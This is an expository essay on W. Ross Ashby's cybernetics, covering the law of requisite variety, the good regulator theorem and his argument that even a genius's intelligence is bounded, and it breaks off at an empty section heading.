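# Whether human minds are bounded and predictable compared with artificial systems

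## What is claimed when human minds are called bounded and predictable?

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and an early theorist of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1950s and early 1960s he argued that human intelligence has a limit, even in geniuses, but that people could still build machines more intelligent than themselves. He reasoned that intelligence depends on information, and that any brain or machine can receive and process only a limited amount of it. His argument does not depend on the claim that a limited mind must be predictable, which readers easily infer from it but which needs separate evidence.

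Ashby did much of this work as director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. At the time, engineers, mathematicians and physiologists were starting to describe thermostats and living bodies in the same terms. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units that changed its own internal settings at random until all four came to rest in a stable state. Ashby (1956) explained the field's vocabulary in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, written for biologists who knew only elementary algebra. In his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) lists Norbert Wiener, Herbert Simon and Robert May among the better-known people Ashby influenced.

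Ashby wrote few papers on intelligence, and they are short. *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981), a collection of Ashby's writings edited by his collaborator Roger Conant, puts three of them under the heading *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. They cover whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer, how to design an "intelligence-amplifier", and what an intelligent machine is. The third, *What is an intelligent machine?* (Ashby, 1961), was written for a computer conference in Los Angeles and states the position most concisely. People can make machines "as intelligent as we please", Ashby wrote, but neither a machine nor a human being can have more intelligence than its powers of receiving and processing information allow. These claims are consistent, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. Each machine has its own ceiling, and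 a builder who wants a higher ceiling can build another machine.

### Variety, entropy, regulators and channels

Ashby began by observing that the information in a message depends on which other messages could have come instead. In his example, two women each receive a note saying "I am well" from a husband in a prison camp. The first woman's husband could have written "slightly ill" or "seriously ill" instead, but the second husband's camp permits only "I am well". The first woman therefore learns something about her husband's health, while the second learns only that her husband is alive.

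So we need to measure the set of possibilities. The *variety* of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in *bits*. One bit separates two possibilities, two bits four, and three bits eight. A die has a variety of six, or about 2.6 bits, and a pack of 52 cards has about 5.7 bits. Using logarithms lets us add varieties. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but can't tell their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. Together, his 3 bits and her 1 bit make 4 bits, so they can sort chicks into sixteen classes.

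Variety also depends on what the observer can distinguish. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell which arm is which sees only 36.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, also measured in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is $H=-\sum p_i\log_2 p_i$. A fair die's entropy equals its variety, 2.6 bits, because all six faces are equally likely. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten has the same variety, but its entropy is only about 2.2 bits for a gambler who knows about the loading. Entropy can never exceed the variety in bits, but it can be much lower, and it can be zero for an observer who knows enough. For example, British traffic lights show four patterns of red, yellow and green in a fixed order. Their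 variety is 2 bits, but a driver who sees the present pattern and knows the order has no uncertainty about the next one.

A *regulator* is anything that selects responses to disturbances so that outcomes stay within an acceptable set. A household thermostat is the standard example. The disturbances are cold nights, open windows and sunshine; the responses are "heater on" and "heater off"; and the acceptable outcomes are temperatures between, say, 19 and 21 degrees. With only those two responses, the thermostat can do nothing about a heat wave. This is an example of Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, according to which a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes by at most the variety of its own responses.

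*Channel capacity* is the greatest rate at which a system can carry information from its input to its output. Another of Ashby's exercises assumes that English has a variety of 10 bits per word and that a speaker utters 120 words a minute, which makes 1,200 bits a minute, or 20 bits a second. A telephone line with a capacity of 10 bits a second could not carry those words as fast as the speaker produces them, so either the speaker would have to slow down or some words would be lost, and the receiver could not recover them. (Real lines carry far more than this because they have to reproduce a voice, not just a list of words.) In a chain of systems, the one with the lowest capacity limits the whole chain. The entry *Variety* in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web quotes Charles Osgood to the effect that two systems can exchange no more alternatives than the poorer of the two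 has available. This matters for people because their eyes, memory and hands may have very different capacities.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

With these terms in hand, three claims about minds come apart.

- **Human capacity is bounded.** There is a finite limit on the information that a person can take in, hold or act on.
- **Human behaviour is predictable.** A stated observer with stated information can forecast it better than a stated baseline.
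- **Artificial systems can have a wider cognitive range.** Within given time and resources they can solve problems, or produce ideas, that people cannot.

Boundedness does not imply predictability. A fair coin has only two states, yet someone who knows only that it is fair can't expect to call it correctly more than half the time. The two ideas are still weakly connected. Principia Cybernetica Web describes variety both as a system's freedom to be in one state or another and as our uncertainty about which state it is in, so we can be only a little uncertain about a system with few states. A blind guess is right half the time for a coin but one time in six for a die. This connection does not help us predict what people say. If each word carries 10 bits, as Ashby supposes, ten words of speech hold 100 bits, or about $10^{30}$ possible sequences, and a speaker gets through ten words in five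 seconds. A person's speech could have a strict upper limit on its variety and still be practically impossible to guess from the size of that limit alone.

Predictability does not imply a bound either. A program that prints the digits of pi is completely predictable, since anyone with a copy of it can work out any digit in advance. Yet on an idealised computer with unlimited memory, it would print digits forever without settling into a repeating cycle.

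The claim about machines is independent of both. Suppose that human capacity is finite. Machines are finite too, as Ashby insisted, and knowing that two quantities are finite does not settle which is larger: a thermostat is a bounded machine with a much narrower range than the person who installed it. The inference fails in the other direction as well. If some machine solved everything that people can solve and more besides, this would show that there are problems people do not solve under the given conditions, but it would not show that human range is finite. (The fractions include all the whole numbers and many other numbers, and the whole numbers still never end.)

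Prediction and range of ability are just as loosely related. If a man orders the same lunch every day, his order is easy to predict, but that doesn't show what theorems he could prove or whether a machine could prove harder ones. And a chess program that beats every living player may predict a beginner's moves poorly, because it computes good moves and the beginner often plays bad ones.

### Predictable by whom, and range in what sense?

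We can test the claim that human behaviour is predictable only if we specify who or what is making the predictions, what information they are based on, how detailed they are, and what baseline they are compared with.

Ashby used a story about a dog to explain why an account of predictability needs an observer. A visitor is sitting in a friend's house when a car goes past outside, and the friend's dog rushes to a corner and cringes. The visitor cannot explain the behaviour, but the friend expects it, knowing that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Ashby generalised from such cases that when part of a fully determined system is out of sight, its behaviour may look erratic, and an observer can sometimes restore predictability by taking the system's past into account. A long record of what someone has done can therefore substitute for observing what is inside their head, at least where past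 events have left lasting traces that govern what the person does now. The digits of pi are also fully determined, but a reader who does not recognise them will guess the next one correctly only about one time in ten.

How predictable a person is depends just as much on the level of detail in the forecast. It is easy to predict that an office worker will come in tomorrow, harder to predict the minute she will arrive, and harder still to predict her first sentence. Predicting what a group will do also differs from predicting what one member will do. A fair die thrown 600 times will probably land on six about 100 times, but this does not make the next throw predictable. Similarly, predicting how many people in a city will travel on Monday does not show that one can predict whether a particular resident will.

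Ashby used a village of 100 men, 82 of them married, to warn that the fraction 0.82 belongs to the village and not to any man in it, since each man is either married or not. The example also shows why a prediction method's success rate should be compared with a baseline. An observer who has never met the villagers and always answers "married" will be right in 82 cases out of 100. The uncertainty about each man was only about 0.68 bits to begin with, against 1 bit for a fair coin. A method that is right 85 per cent of the time therefore improves on that observer by only three percentage points, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time does worse. But 80 per cent would be remarkable for predicting which of 52 cards someone was about to draw.

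"Cognitive range" has its own ambiguity, because people use the phrase for at least four things:

- **Speed**: how quickly a system solves problems that others can also solve. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any clerk.
- **Difficulty**: how hard a problem it can solve within one field. Conant noted that while he was editing Ashby's papers a computer program had beaten the world backgammon champion.
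- **Breadth**: how many different fields it can work in. A program for backgammon has next to none.
- **Diversity of output**: how many different things it produces. A random generator of letters will print more distinct pages than all the novelists who ever lived, nearly all of them worthless.

A system can be far ahead of people in one of these senses and far behind in another, so saying only that machines have "a wider range" is nearly meaningless. The senses also overlap when time is limited. With endless paper and patience, a clerk could work through any computation that a digital computer performs, and the computer's only advantage would be speed. If both have only an hour, the difference in speed becomes a difference in which problems they can solve. The definition therefore has to mention time and resources.

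### The argument in numbered steps

Ashby defined intelligence as *appropriate selection*, which means picking an acceptable answer or action from a set of possibilities more often than chance would. Conant's introduction gives the examples of choosing a chess move from the legal moves and choosing the answer to a test question from the available answers. On this view, producing candidates is easy and the hard part is finding the right one. An *intelligence amplifier* is a machine that performs more selection than its designer put into it.

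Steps 1 to 4, 6 and 7 in the list below restate Ashby's own reasoning. Extending it to whole societies, today's artificial systems or the forecasting of behaviour also requires the other steps, any of which could be false even if Ashby's are true.

1. Solving a problem, or acting intelligently, comes down to appropriate selection.
2. Any system, living or artificial, can achieve appropriate selection only by using information that it has received and processed.
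3. Every person can take in, hold and act on only a finite amount of information in a given time.
4. Therefore every person's intelligence has a limit, a genius's included (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Language, writing and culture raise this limit but do not remove it.
6. People can build a machine that performs more selection than its designers put into it, and nothing holds the capacity of such a machine down to the human level.
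7. Therefore people can build machines with a wider cognitive range than their own (from 4 and 6).
8. Some artificial systems of 2025 and 2026 already have a wider range than people, in at least one of the four senses.
9. An observer with suitable information can forecast human behaviour better than a stated baseline.
10. This holds for exceptional people as well as for ordinary ones.
11. A machine with a wider range than people could predict them better than they could predict it.

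## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

Step 2 of the argument, that any system needs information to select well, depends on the law of requisite variety. Ashby proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by counting cells in a table, without assuming anything about brains, machines or physics.

A good regulator stops the variety of the disturbances from reaching the thing it regulates, so variety can be used to measure how well it works. Ashby explained this with a buyer who tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances. The temperature record of one bath rises and falls, so the buyer could work out from it when heat or cold reached the water. The other record is nearly flat and gives no such information, which is why the buyer prefers the second bath. Similarly, someone in a room with drawn blinds and a very good air-conditioner can't tell whether it is hot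 outside.

### A game with rows and columns

Ashby recast regulation as a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). Both can see a table of outcomes. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where the two cross is the outcome. R wants to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Here is a small example:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
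|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | f | d |
| 2 | c | a | e |
| 3 | d | c | a |
| 4 | b | d | f |
| 5 | e | b | c |
| 6 | f | e | b |

No outcome appears twice in the same column. Ashby began with tables of this kind because R gets no help from repeated outcomes. If R always plays α, D's six moves lead to six different outcomes. If R can also play β, it can limit the outcomes to three (a for rows 1 and 2, d for rows 3 and 4, e for rows 5 and 6). With all three moves, R can limit them to two, a and b.

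R cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than two. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can cover at most three of the six rows. In general, a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns leaves at least $r/c$ different outcomes, however skilfully R plays.

If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Let $V_D$ be the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ that of the responses and $V_E$ that of the outcomes. Then

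$$V_E \ge V_D - V_R.$$

The law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator, R, can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose the disturbances have a variety of 10 bits (1,024 possibilities) and R must hold the outcomes to 2 bits (four possibilities). R then needs at least 8 bits of response, or 256 different moves. With only 7 bits, or 128 moves, at least eight outcomes would remain possible. There is always at least one outcome, so 12 bits of response can do no more than 10 against these disturbances. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) makes this limit explicit by giving the minimum variety of outcomes as the larger of $V_D - V_R$ and zero, where $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances and $V_R$ is the variety of the responses, both in bits.

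In simple cases the law is close to a truism, as Ashby admitted. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and focus, the camera must have at least twenty settings. The law is more useful for systems in which the answer is not obvious, and there it is often stated as a rate. In one of Ashby's exercises, the officers on a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and turn the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. If these controls are normally enough to keep the ship fully safe, then gusts, traffic and shoals normally bring no more than about 6.3 bits of disturbance a second.

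Ashby also applied the law to politics, where it is much harder to use. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That figure depends on who counts as the regulator. If the regulator includes the police and party officials, it has the variety of thousands of people, although Hitler's orders to them still have to pass through one man. Ashby left the claim for future testing and valued it mainly because it was exact.

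### The same law in entropies

Counting gives a daily nuisance the same weight as a once-in-a-century flood. Ashby proved the law a second time with entropies, which take frequency into account and also apply to disturbances that continue indefinitely. $H(D)$, $H(R)$ and $H(E)$ are the entropies of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and $H(R\mid D)$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains when we know the disturbance.

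The proof starts from the joint uncertainty about D and R, which we can add up in either order:

$$H(D)+H(R\mid D)=H(R)+H(D\mid R).$$

The rule that no outcome repeats within a column now becomes the condition that, for someone who knows R's move, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: $H(E\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)$. Substituting gives

$$H(D)+H(R\mid D)\le H(R)+H(E\mid R)=H(R,E)\le H(R)+H(E).$$

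The last step holds because the joint uncertainty about two variables never exceeds the sum of their separate uncertainties. Rearranging, we get

$$H(E)\ge H(D)+H(R\mid D)-H(R).$$

The new term, $H(R\mid D)$, is the part of R's variety that doesn't depend on the disturbance, and it raises the lower bound on $H(E)$. Suppose there are four equally likely disturbances, so that $H(D)$ is 2 bits, and a regulator uses four responses equally often, so that $H(R)$ is also 2 bits. If each disturbance has its own response, $H(R\mid D)$ and the lower bound are both zero. If the regulator can detect only which pair the disturbance belongs to, and picks at random between two responses for that pair, both are 1 bit. If it ignores the disturbance and picks at random among all four responses, both are 2 bits, and the lower bound is the same as with no regulator. Someone who saw only the responses couldn't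 distinguish these three regulators, because random variation counts toward $H(R)$ even though it doesn't help to regulate.

The entropy form can also make a regulator's task look much smaller than the counting form does. Suppose that one of the 1,024 disturbances occurs 99 per cent of the time and the others share the remaining 1 per cent equally. $H(D)$ is then only about 0.18 bits instead of 10. A regulator that can handle only the common disturbance will perform well on average, even if one of the rare ones is fatal.

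Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, had already proved a closely related result about communication, theorem 10 in his account of the theory. As Ashby put it, a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as the amount of information the channel can carry. Suppose that a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred of them, and an assistant who can see both ends sends corrections to the receiver. There are only about ten errors a second, but the assistant also has to indicate where they are, which takes at least 81 bits a second on average. A slower correction channel leaves some of the errors in place.

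Shannon's theorem becomes Ashby's law when "disturbance" replaces "noise" and "regulator" replaces "correction channel". The message then has zero entropy, because a regulator is meant to produce the same outcome every time. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991, a reprint of a 1958 paper) that the law came out of work on regulation in biology and that he noticed the connection to Shannon's theorem afterwards.

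### Why an ideal regulator is predictable

For a given variety of responses, the floor is lowest when $H(R\mid D)$ is zero, which means the disturbance completely determines the response. Anyone who knows the disturbance and the rule linking the two can therefore predict what such a regulator will do.

Its behaviour can still vary widely. In Ashby's example, a searchlight accurately follows an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, but its error relative to the aircraft stays at zero. An observer who can see the aircraft could predict where the beam will point next, with an error no larger than the aircraft's next movement, while an observer who can see only the beam has to guess the whole flight path. As in Ashby's story of the dog, predictability depends on what the observer knows, and improving the searchlight makes the beam more predictable only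 to the observer who can see the aircraft.

Knowing the rule is also a hard condition to meet. With 1,024 disturbances and 256 responses, a rule is a list of 1,024 entries of 8 bits each, or 8,192 bits. A few examples may be enough to learn a rule that has a pattern, as the searchlight's does, but if there is no pattern, an observer has to see each disturbance occur to learn its entry.

Ideal regulation does not force a single response when several responses to the same disturbance are equally good. In one of Ashby's tables, R has several winning replies to D's third move and can choose among them at random without doing worse. The entropy formula allows for this. Suppose there are two equally likely disturbances and four responses, with a different pair of responses working perfectly against each disturbance. A regulator that chooses at random within the right pair has $H(D)=1$, $H(R)=2$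 and $H(R\mid D)=1$, so the floor on outcome entropy is still zero. The regulator has one more bit of variety than it needs and can use that bit to be unpredictable.

The order of play matters too. R moves second in Ashby's game, so R loses nothing if D knows R's rule. In rock-paper-scissors the players move at the same time, and a player whose opponent can predict the next move will lose. So the fact that an ideal regulator is determinate gives no reason to expect a good player of simultaneous games to be predictable.

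### What the law leaves out

The law gives only a necessary condition for regulation. Another of Ashby's exercises describes an insect that faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000. The dangers bring at most 10 bits a second, so the law does not rule out a perfect defence. The insect may still be eaten if its legs are slow or its brain connects the signal for "bird" to the wrong muscles. The arrangement of the table can also defeat a regulator. In the table where R has several replies to D's third move, there is an outcome that R can never force, whatever D does.

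Nor does every disturbance need a response of its own, because the environment or the body may absorb some of the variety. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to the same negligible effect, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. To cover such cases he let each outcome appear up to $k$ times in a column, and the law becomes

$$V_E \ge V_D - \log_2 k - V_R.$$

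In the entropy version, a constant $K$ replaces $\log_2 k$. In the earlier example, R had to hold 10 bits of disturbance to 2 bits of outcome, which took 8 bits of response. If a shell makes the disturbances equivalent in groups of sixteen, it absorbs 4 bits, and R needs only 4 bits of response, or 16 moves instead of 256. An animal or a machine may likewise cope with a complicated world because much of the complication makes no difference to it, so it is risky to infer from its coping how much variety it must have.

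The law doesn't account for how hard it is to find the right response. R can look at the table and pick a cell, but outside the game, working out which cell to pick can be the whole difficulty. A chess player who misses a winning move can see the whole board and could legally play that move, but lacks the time or skill to work out which one it is. Two regulators with the same responses and the same view of the disturbances have the same floor, even if one needs a second to compute its reply and the other needs a century.

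Ashby stressed that no new circuit or material could overthrow the law, since it is a statement about how one can arrange things in a rectangle. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot. The law applies equally to brains and machines, so it gives no basis for ranking one above the other. Finding out which could better regulate a given environment requires measuring how many responses each has and how well those responses match the disturbances. Ashby's further claim that human intelligence has a ceiling therefore also needs a premise about the capacity of brains.

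### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later made a stronger claim about what regulation requires. Engineers designing a complex regulator often start by building a model, for example of the traffic around an airport. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that a model is necessary. If they were right, a brain that regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently would have to learn by forming models of its environment. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on this idea.

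Their setting resembles the game, but without any restriction on which outcomes may repeat. Each state of the system has a fixed probability. The regulator responds to the state, possibly with some randomness, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

The proof has two steps. Conant and Ashby first showed that all the responses an optimal regulator might make in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could always choose the one whose outcome was already more common overall. This would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives an example with three equally likely states.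 The regulator produces the same outcome in two of the states, and in the third it tosses a coin between a response that produces that outcome and one that doesn't. The common outcome then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that produces the common outcome, the entropy would be zero.

The second step deals with states of the system in which several responses give the same outcome. The regulator can settle on one response for each of these states, so that its response depends only on the state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator the simplest optimal one, and they call it a "model" of the system because it maps the system's states to responses.

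This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, and dismissed those as unnecessarily complex. A regulator that tosses a coin between equally good responses is one example. Even for the rest, "model" means very little. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state from the start. A regulator that passed its input through unchanged could count as a model without reconstructing anything.

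The philosopher Imran Thobani takes the objection further in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). He imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest optimal policy is to hold the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a mapping, so by the theorem's definition the putter is a model of the hole's location, even though its angle would be the same wherever the hole was. Thobani lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have nevertheless cited the theorem as showing that brains or robots need internal models.

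There are two further weaknesses. The first is that low entropy makes outcomes uniform but doesn't make them good, which is also a problem for any use of the law that considers only how varied the outcomes are. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The second concerns ordinary thermostats, which sense the room's temperature and not the weather or the open window that changed it. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and considered it inferior because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs. By contrast, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air senses the cold through its skin and starts producing heat before its blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby held that the theorem covers error control too, but Wentworth considers its content trivial there.

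Wentworth obtains a better theorem by adding a memory. His regulator receives data about the system and must store what it will need before it is given a task. Suppose that any two different states of knowledge about the system would call for different actions in at least one possible task, and that the regulator performs optimally and stores no more than it needs. What it stores must then be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. Similarly, a visitor to a town can memorise one route if the only errand is to find the station, but would do better to remember the map if the errand could be anywhere.

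Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what "having a model" means. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which states the environment might be in, which change consistently with what the agent senses. But the observer attributes these beliefs to the agent, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform their tasks without an apparent internal model.

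Conant and Ashby's conclusion about the brain therefore doesn't follow from their proof. Wentworth's version comes closer to supporting it, since animals have limited memories and don't know in advance what they will have to do. But that version is exact only for a regulator that performs optimally and stores nothing unnecessary, and only evidence about actual brains could show how closely they meet those conditions.

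## Why did Ashby hold that even a genius is bounded?

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that people facing a problem too complicated for them are wrong to hope, as they often do, that an exceptional mind will solve it. Civilisation had outgrown its members' understanding, he wrote, and so "we think of a Napoleon or an Archimedes". He compared this to the Romans, who met engineering problems that called for extreme strength and may have considered breeding stronger slaves. Even the strongest slave would have mattered little beside a steam engine. To make the same point about the mind, Ashby had to show that the best human intellects have a limit too. He offered one argument from information theory and a much weaker one from test scores.

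### From intelligence tests to channel capacity

Ashby argued in his 1958 paper on requisite variety that intelligence tests measure appropriate selection. Because such selection is subject to the law of requisite variety, he concluded that a man's intelligence "cannot exceed his capacity as a transducer". A transducer is anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a microphone, a thermostat or a filing clerk.

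Ashby's 1956 paper uses a children's test to show that tests measure selection. The child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe in a row. The tester hides all three, covers the dog, shows the row again and asks what is under the cover. The child passes by picking "dog" out of all the words it could have said. The selection is easier to see in a multiple-choice exam. Twenty questions with four options each allow about a trillion answer sheets, so picking the one perfect sheet is a 40-bit selection.

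To show why selection needs information, Ashby imagined one person, A, who has to pick one object from N on instructions from another person, B. If the objects come up one at a time, B signals "reject" until the right one appears, then "accept". This is wasteful because B's next signal is nearly always "reject". B does best by halving the remaining set with each signal, which takes $\log_2 N$ signals. For 1,024 objects that is ten signals, compared with about 500 on average if the objects come up singly. However clever A is, A cannot manage with fewer than ten except by guessing, and each missing signal halves the chance that the guess is right. Similarly, an exam candidate with only 10 of the 40 bits needed for a perfect sheet would produce one about once in a billion attempts. The other 30 bits could come from the questions, from memory or from a neighbour's desk, but they have to pass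 through the candidate to reach the answer sheet, so the candidate's capacity limits the score.

In his 1961 conference paper, Ashby applied the same limit to computers. He first set aside the processes peculiar to living brains, calling them "neither intelligent nor stupid, neither good nor bad". That left goal-seeking, in which both people and computers show their powers by appropriate selection. Conant read Ashby as arguing against the idea that the brain is a magical device, and concluded in his introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that even the "so-called 'genius'" cannot escape the laws of information.

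Ashby's standard is doing better than chance, so his claim covers only what someone can do reliably. A lucky guesser may match any genius once, so one brilliant answer would not refute the claim. A long run of right answers from someone without access to the relevant information would refute it, or at least give people reason to look for a hidden source.

### Genius as winnowing

Ashby admired geniuses for how well they select ideas. Most people admire them for having ideas, but he thought nothing was easier to produce. In his 1956 paper he treated the equation $\cos^2 x+\sin^2 x=1$ as 13 symbols, each chosen from 50. There are about $2^{73}$ such strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify any one. If we read a molecule's turns to left and right as binary digits, Ashby calculated, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times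 a second. A doodling child may write it too, but is no mathematician, because the child will just as happily write that the sum equals 2. With training the child stops writing the false versions and becomes, as Ashby put it, less productive and more selective. He thought a genius has the same power of discrimination at a much higher level.

Nobody could do mathematics by sifting random strings, though. Checking $2^{73}$ strings at one a second would take about 300 trillion years. If someone could judge each of the 13 symbols separately, 650 trials would be enough, because each place has only 50 candidates. Ashby called this selection by components. Real mathematicians presumably work between these extremes, rejecting whole families of expressions without writing any down. Winnowing in Ashby's sense must therefore include knowing what not to try, and most of that knowledge doesn't appear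 in the finished work.

This may be why genius looks like magic. In his handwritten card index of aphorisms, Ashby defined a genius as a man who "shows the public only the results of his labours", and a magician as one who does not show all that is significant. In both cases, as with the dog that cringed at a passing car, the observer sees the behaviour but not the history that would explain it. ashby.info's *Genius*, an index page for his journal, lists entries from 1960 and 1961 on trial and error by geniuses, the method of the mathematician Gauss, and Dickens's view that eloquence comes from thinking about the subject. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) also lists a chapter on genius that Ashby wrote with C. C. Walker for a 1968 book on abnormal psychology.

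According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, intelligence involves drawing appropriate distinctions as well as choosing among the things distinguished, and Ashby dealt mostly with the choosing. In his example, the 50 symbols are given. Somebody had to invent the cosine and its notation before there was a set of $2^{73}$ strings to choose from. Ashby could reply that inventing a notation is also a selection, from all possible notations. The limit would then still apply, since a notation that suits its purpose better than a random one would also reflects information about that purpose. But nobody knows how to count the possible notations, so we can't use the theory to calculate how much selection the inventor performed.

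### The argument from test scores

Ashby's other argument rested on a graph of adult IQ scores. The 1956 paper reproduces a distribution that the American psychologist David Wechsler had published in 1944, drawn on an axis that runs to 400. Ashby pointed to "the absolute emptiness on the right". He wrote that other tests had given much the same result, with few people scoring above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that human intellectual powers are as bounded as human muscles.

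But the emptiness at the top of the scale comes from the way psychologists build it. A modern IQ score gives a person's rank among people of the same age. The test's publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the results and converts the ranks into a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 150 is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 2,300 scores that high or higher. A score of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 76 billion. With roughly 8 billion people alive, we should expect nobody to score 200, whatever human brains can do. A sample of 2,000 people could not reveal such a person anyway, because coming first out of 2,000 converts to a score of only about 149.

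Suppose an engineer used this method to score a thousand steam engines for power. The best engine would get about 146, far below 200. If next year's engines were all ten times as powerful, the scores would not change. So the absence of scores near 200 is not evidence of a physical limit for engines or for people.

The comparison with muscles fails for the same reason. We measure lifting in kilograms, and a kilogram stays the same however many people can lift it. If nobody has ever lifted a certain weight, we learn something about bodies. IQ points have no such fixed unit, so it makes no sense to multiply them, as Ashby did when he calculated that a worker with a 10,000-fold intelligence amplifier would have "an I.Q. of a million". Even the absence of scores above 200 depends on the formula. Older tests for children divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old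 who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200.

Ashby himself doubted the tests. On another card he wrote that an intelligence test measures only how far the tester and the subject think alike, and on a third that a general intelligence is no more likely than a universal weapon. If that is right, the scores could not have supported his conclusion even on a better scale. There may still be a ceiling, but finding it would require measuring performance in absolute units, such as bits per second.

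### How a short rule can answer endless questions

The argument from information doesn't depend on IQ scores, but it has its own difficulties. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two ten-digit numbers. There are nearly $10^{20}$ such pairs, and a table of their products would take up more than $10^{21}$ bits. The child needs only the hundred products of single digits, which fit into 700 bits, and some instructions for carrying. If so little stored information gives the right answer to so many questions, it is hard to see how information limits the child.

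The limit applies to how much the child can do in a given time. Two ten-digit numbers carry about 66 bits, and the child has to take in all of them, carry out a hundred small multiplications and add up the results. The rule lets the child answer a practically endless list of questions, but only a few dozen in a day. Ashby's theory allows for rules of this kind. In his 1956 paper, he treats every law, "whether parliamentary, or natural, or algebraic", as a constraint that narrows the range of possibilities. Four chair legs that moved independently would have 24 degrees of freedom, but a whole chair has only six, so someone carrying one has far less to control than the number of parts would suggest.

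The objection does mean that we have to state the conclusion more carefully. We can't infer from a limit on capacity which problems people can never solve, because someone with a good rule, enough paper and enough time can keep going indefinitely.

Ashby's conclusion depends heavily on the word "processed" in his phrase "received and processed". Someone who is given the product of two enormous prime numbers has received all the information needed to recover them, but might not find them in a lifetime. The law of requisite variety does not account for how hard an answer is to find, so Ashby's conclusion covers such cases only if we add a separate limit on how much work a brain can do.

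### Information that arrived earlier

When a doctor glances at a rash for a second and names the disease, most of the information needed for the diagnosis came from years of training. Someone who counted only the information in the glance would think the doctor had exceeded the law's limit.

In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Conant answers by counting the earlier information as well. He wrote that genes and decades of learning have programmed people heavily for their everyday surroundings, so comparing "smart" brains with "stupid" computers on everyday tasks is biased against the computers. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes Ashby on how genes and learning combine. A kitten's genes give it a means of learning and a tendency to play, but not detailed instructions for catching a mouse, and it learns the finer points from mice.

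Ashby also used a small example to calculate how much earlier information can shorten a search. A searcher has to find a black square on a board where 40 squares are black. If the black squares are placed at random, the search takes about 3.6 trials on average. If the searcher has learned from experience that the black squares form chequered patches with white areas between them, they can jump elsewhere after two white squares in a row, and the average is no more than about 2.4. Someone who saw only the second search and didn't know about the searcher's experience might attribute the result to intuition.

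This reply preserves the law but makes Ashby's claim about people much harder to test. Whenever someone selects better than their present information seems to allow, a defender can say that the missing information must have come earlier, and nobody has a full record of what a person has seen and heard. At only 20 bits a second, the rate in Ashby's exercise about speech, a person awake sixteen hours a day would take in about 17 billion bits over forty years. The human genome, with three billion letters of four kinds, could hold up to 6 billion more. These amounts are finite, as Ashby's argument requires, but far too large to noticeably limit what a doctor can say about a rash.

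### Is the limit too loose to matter?

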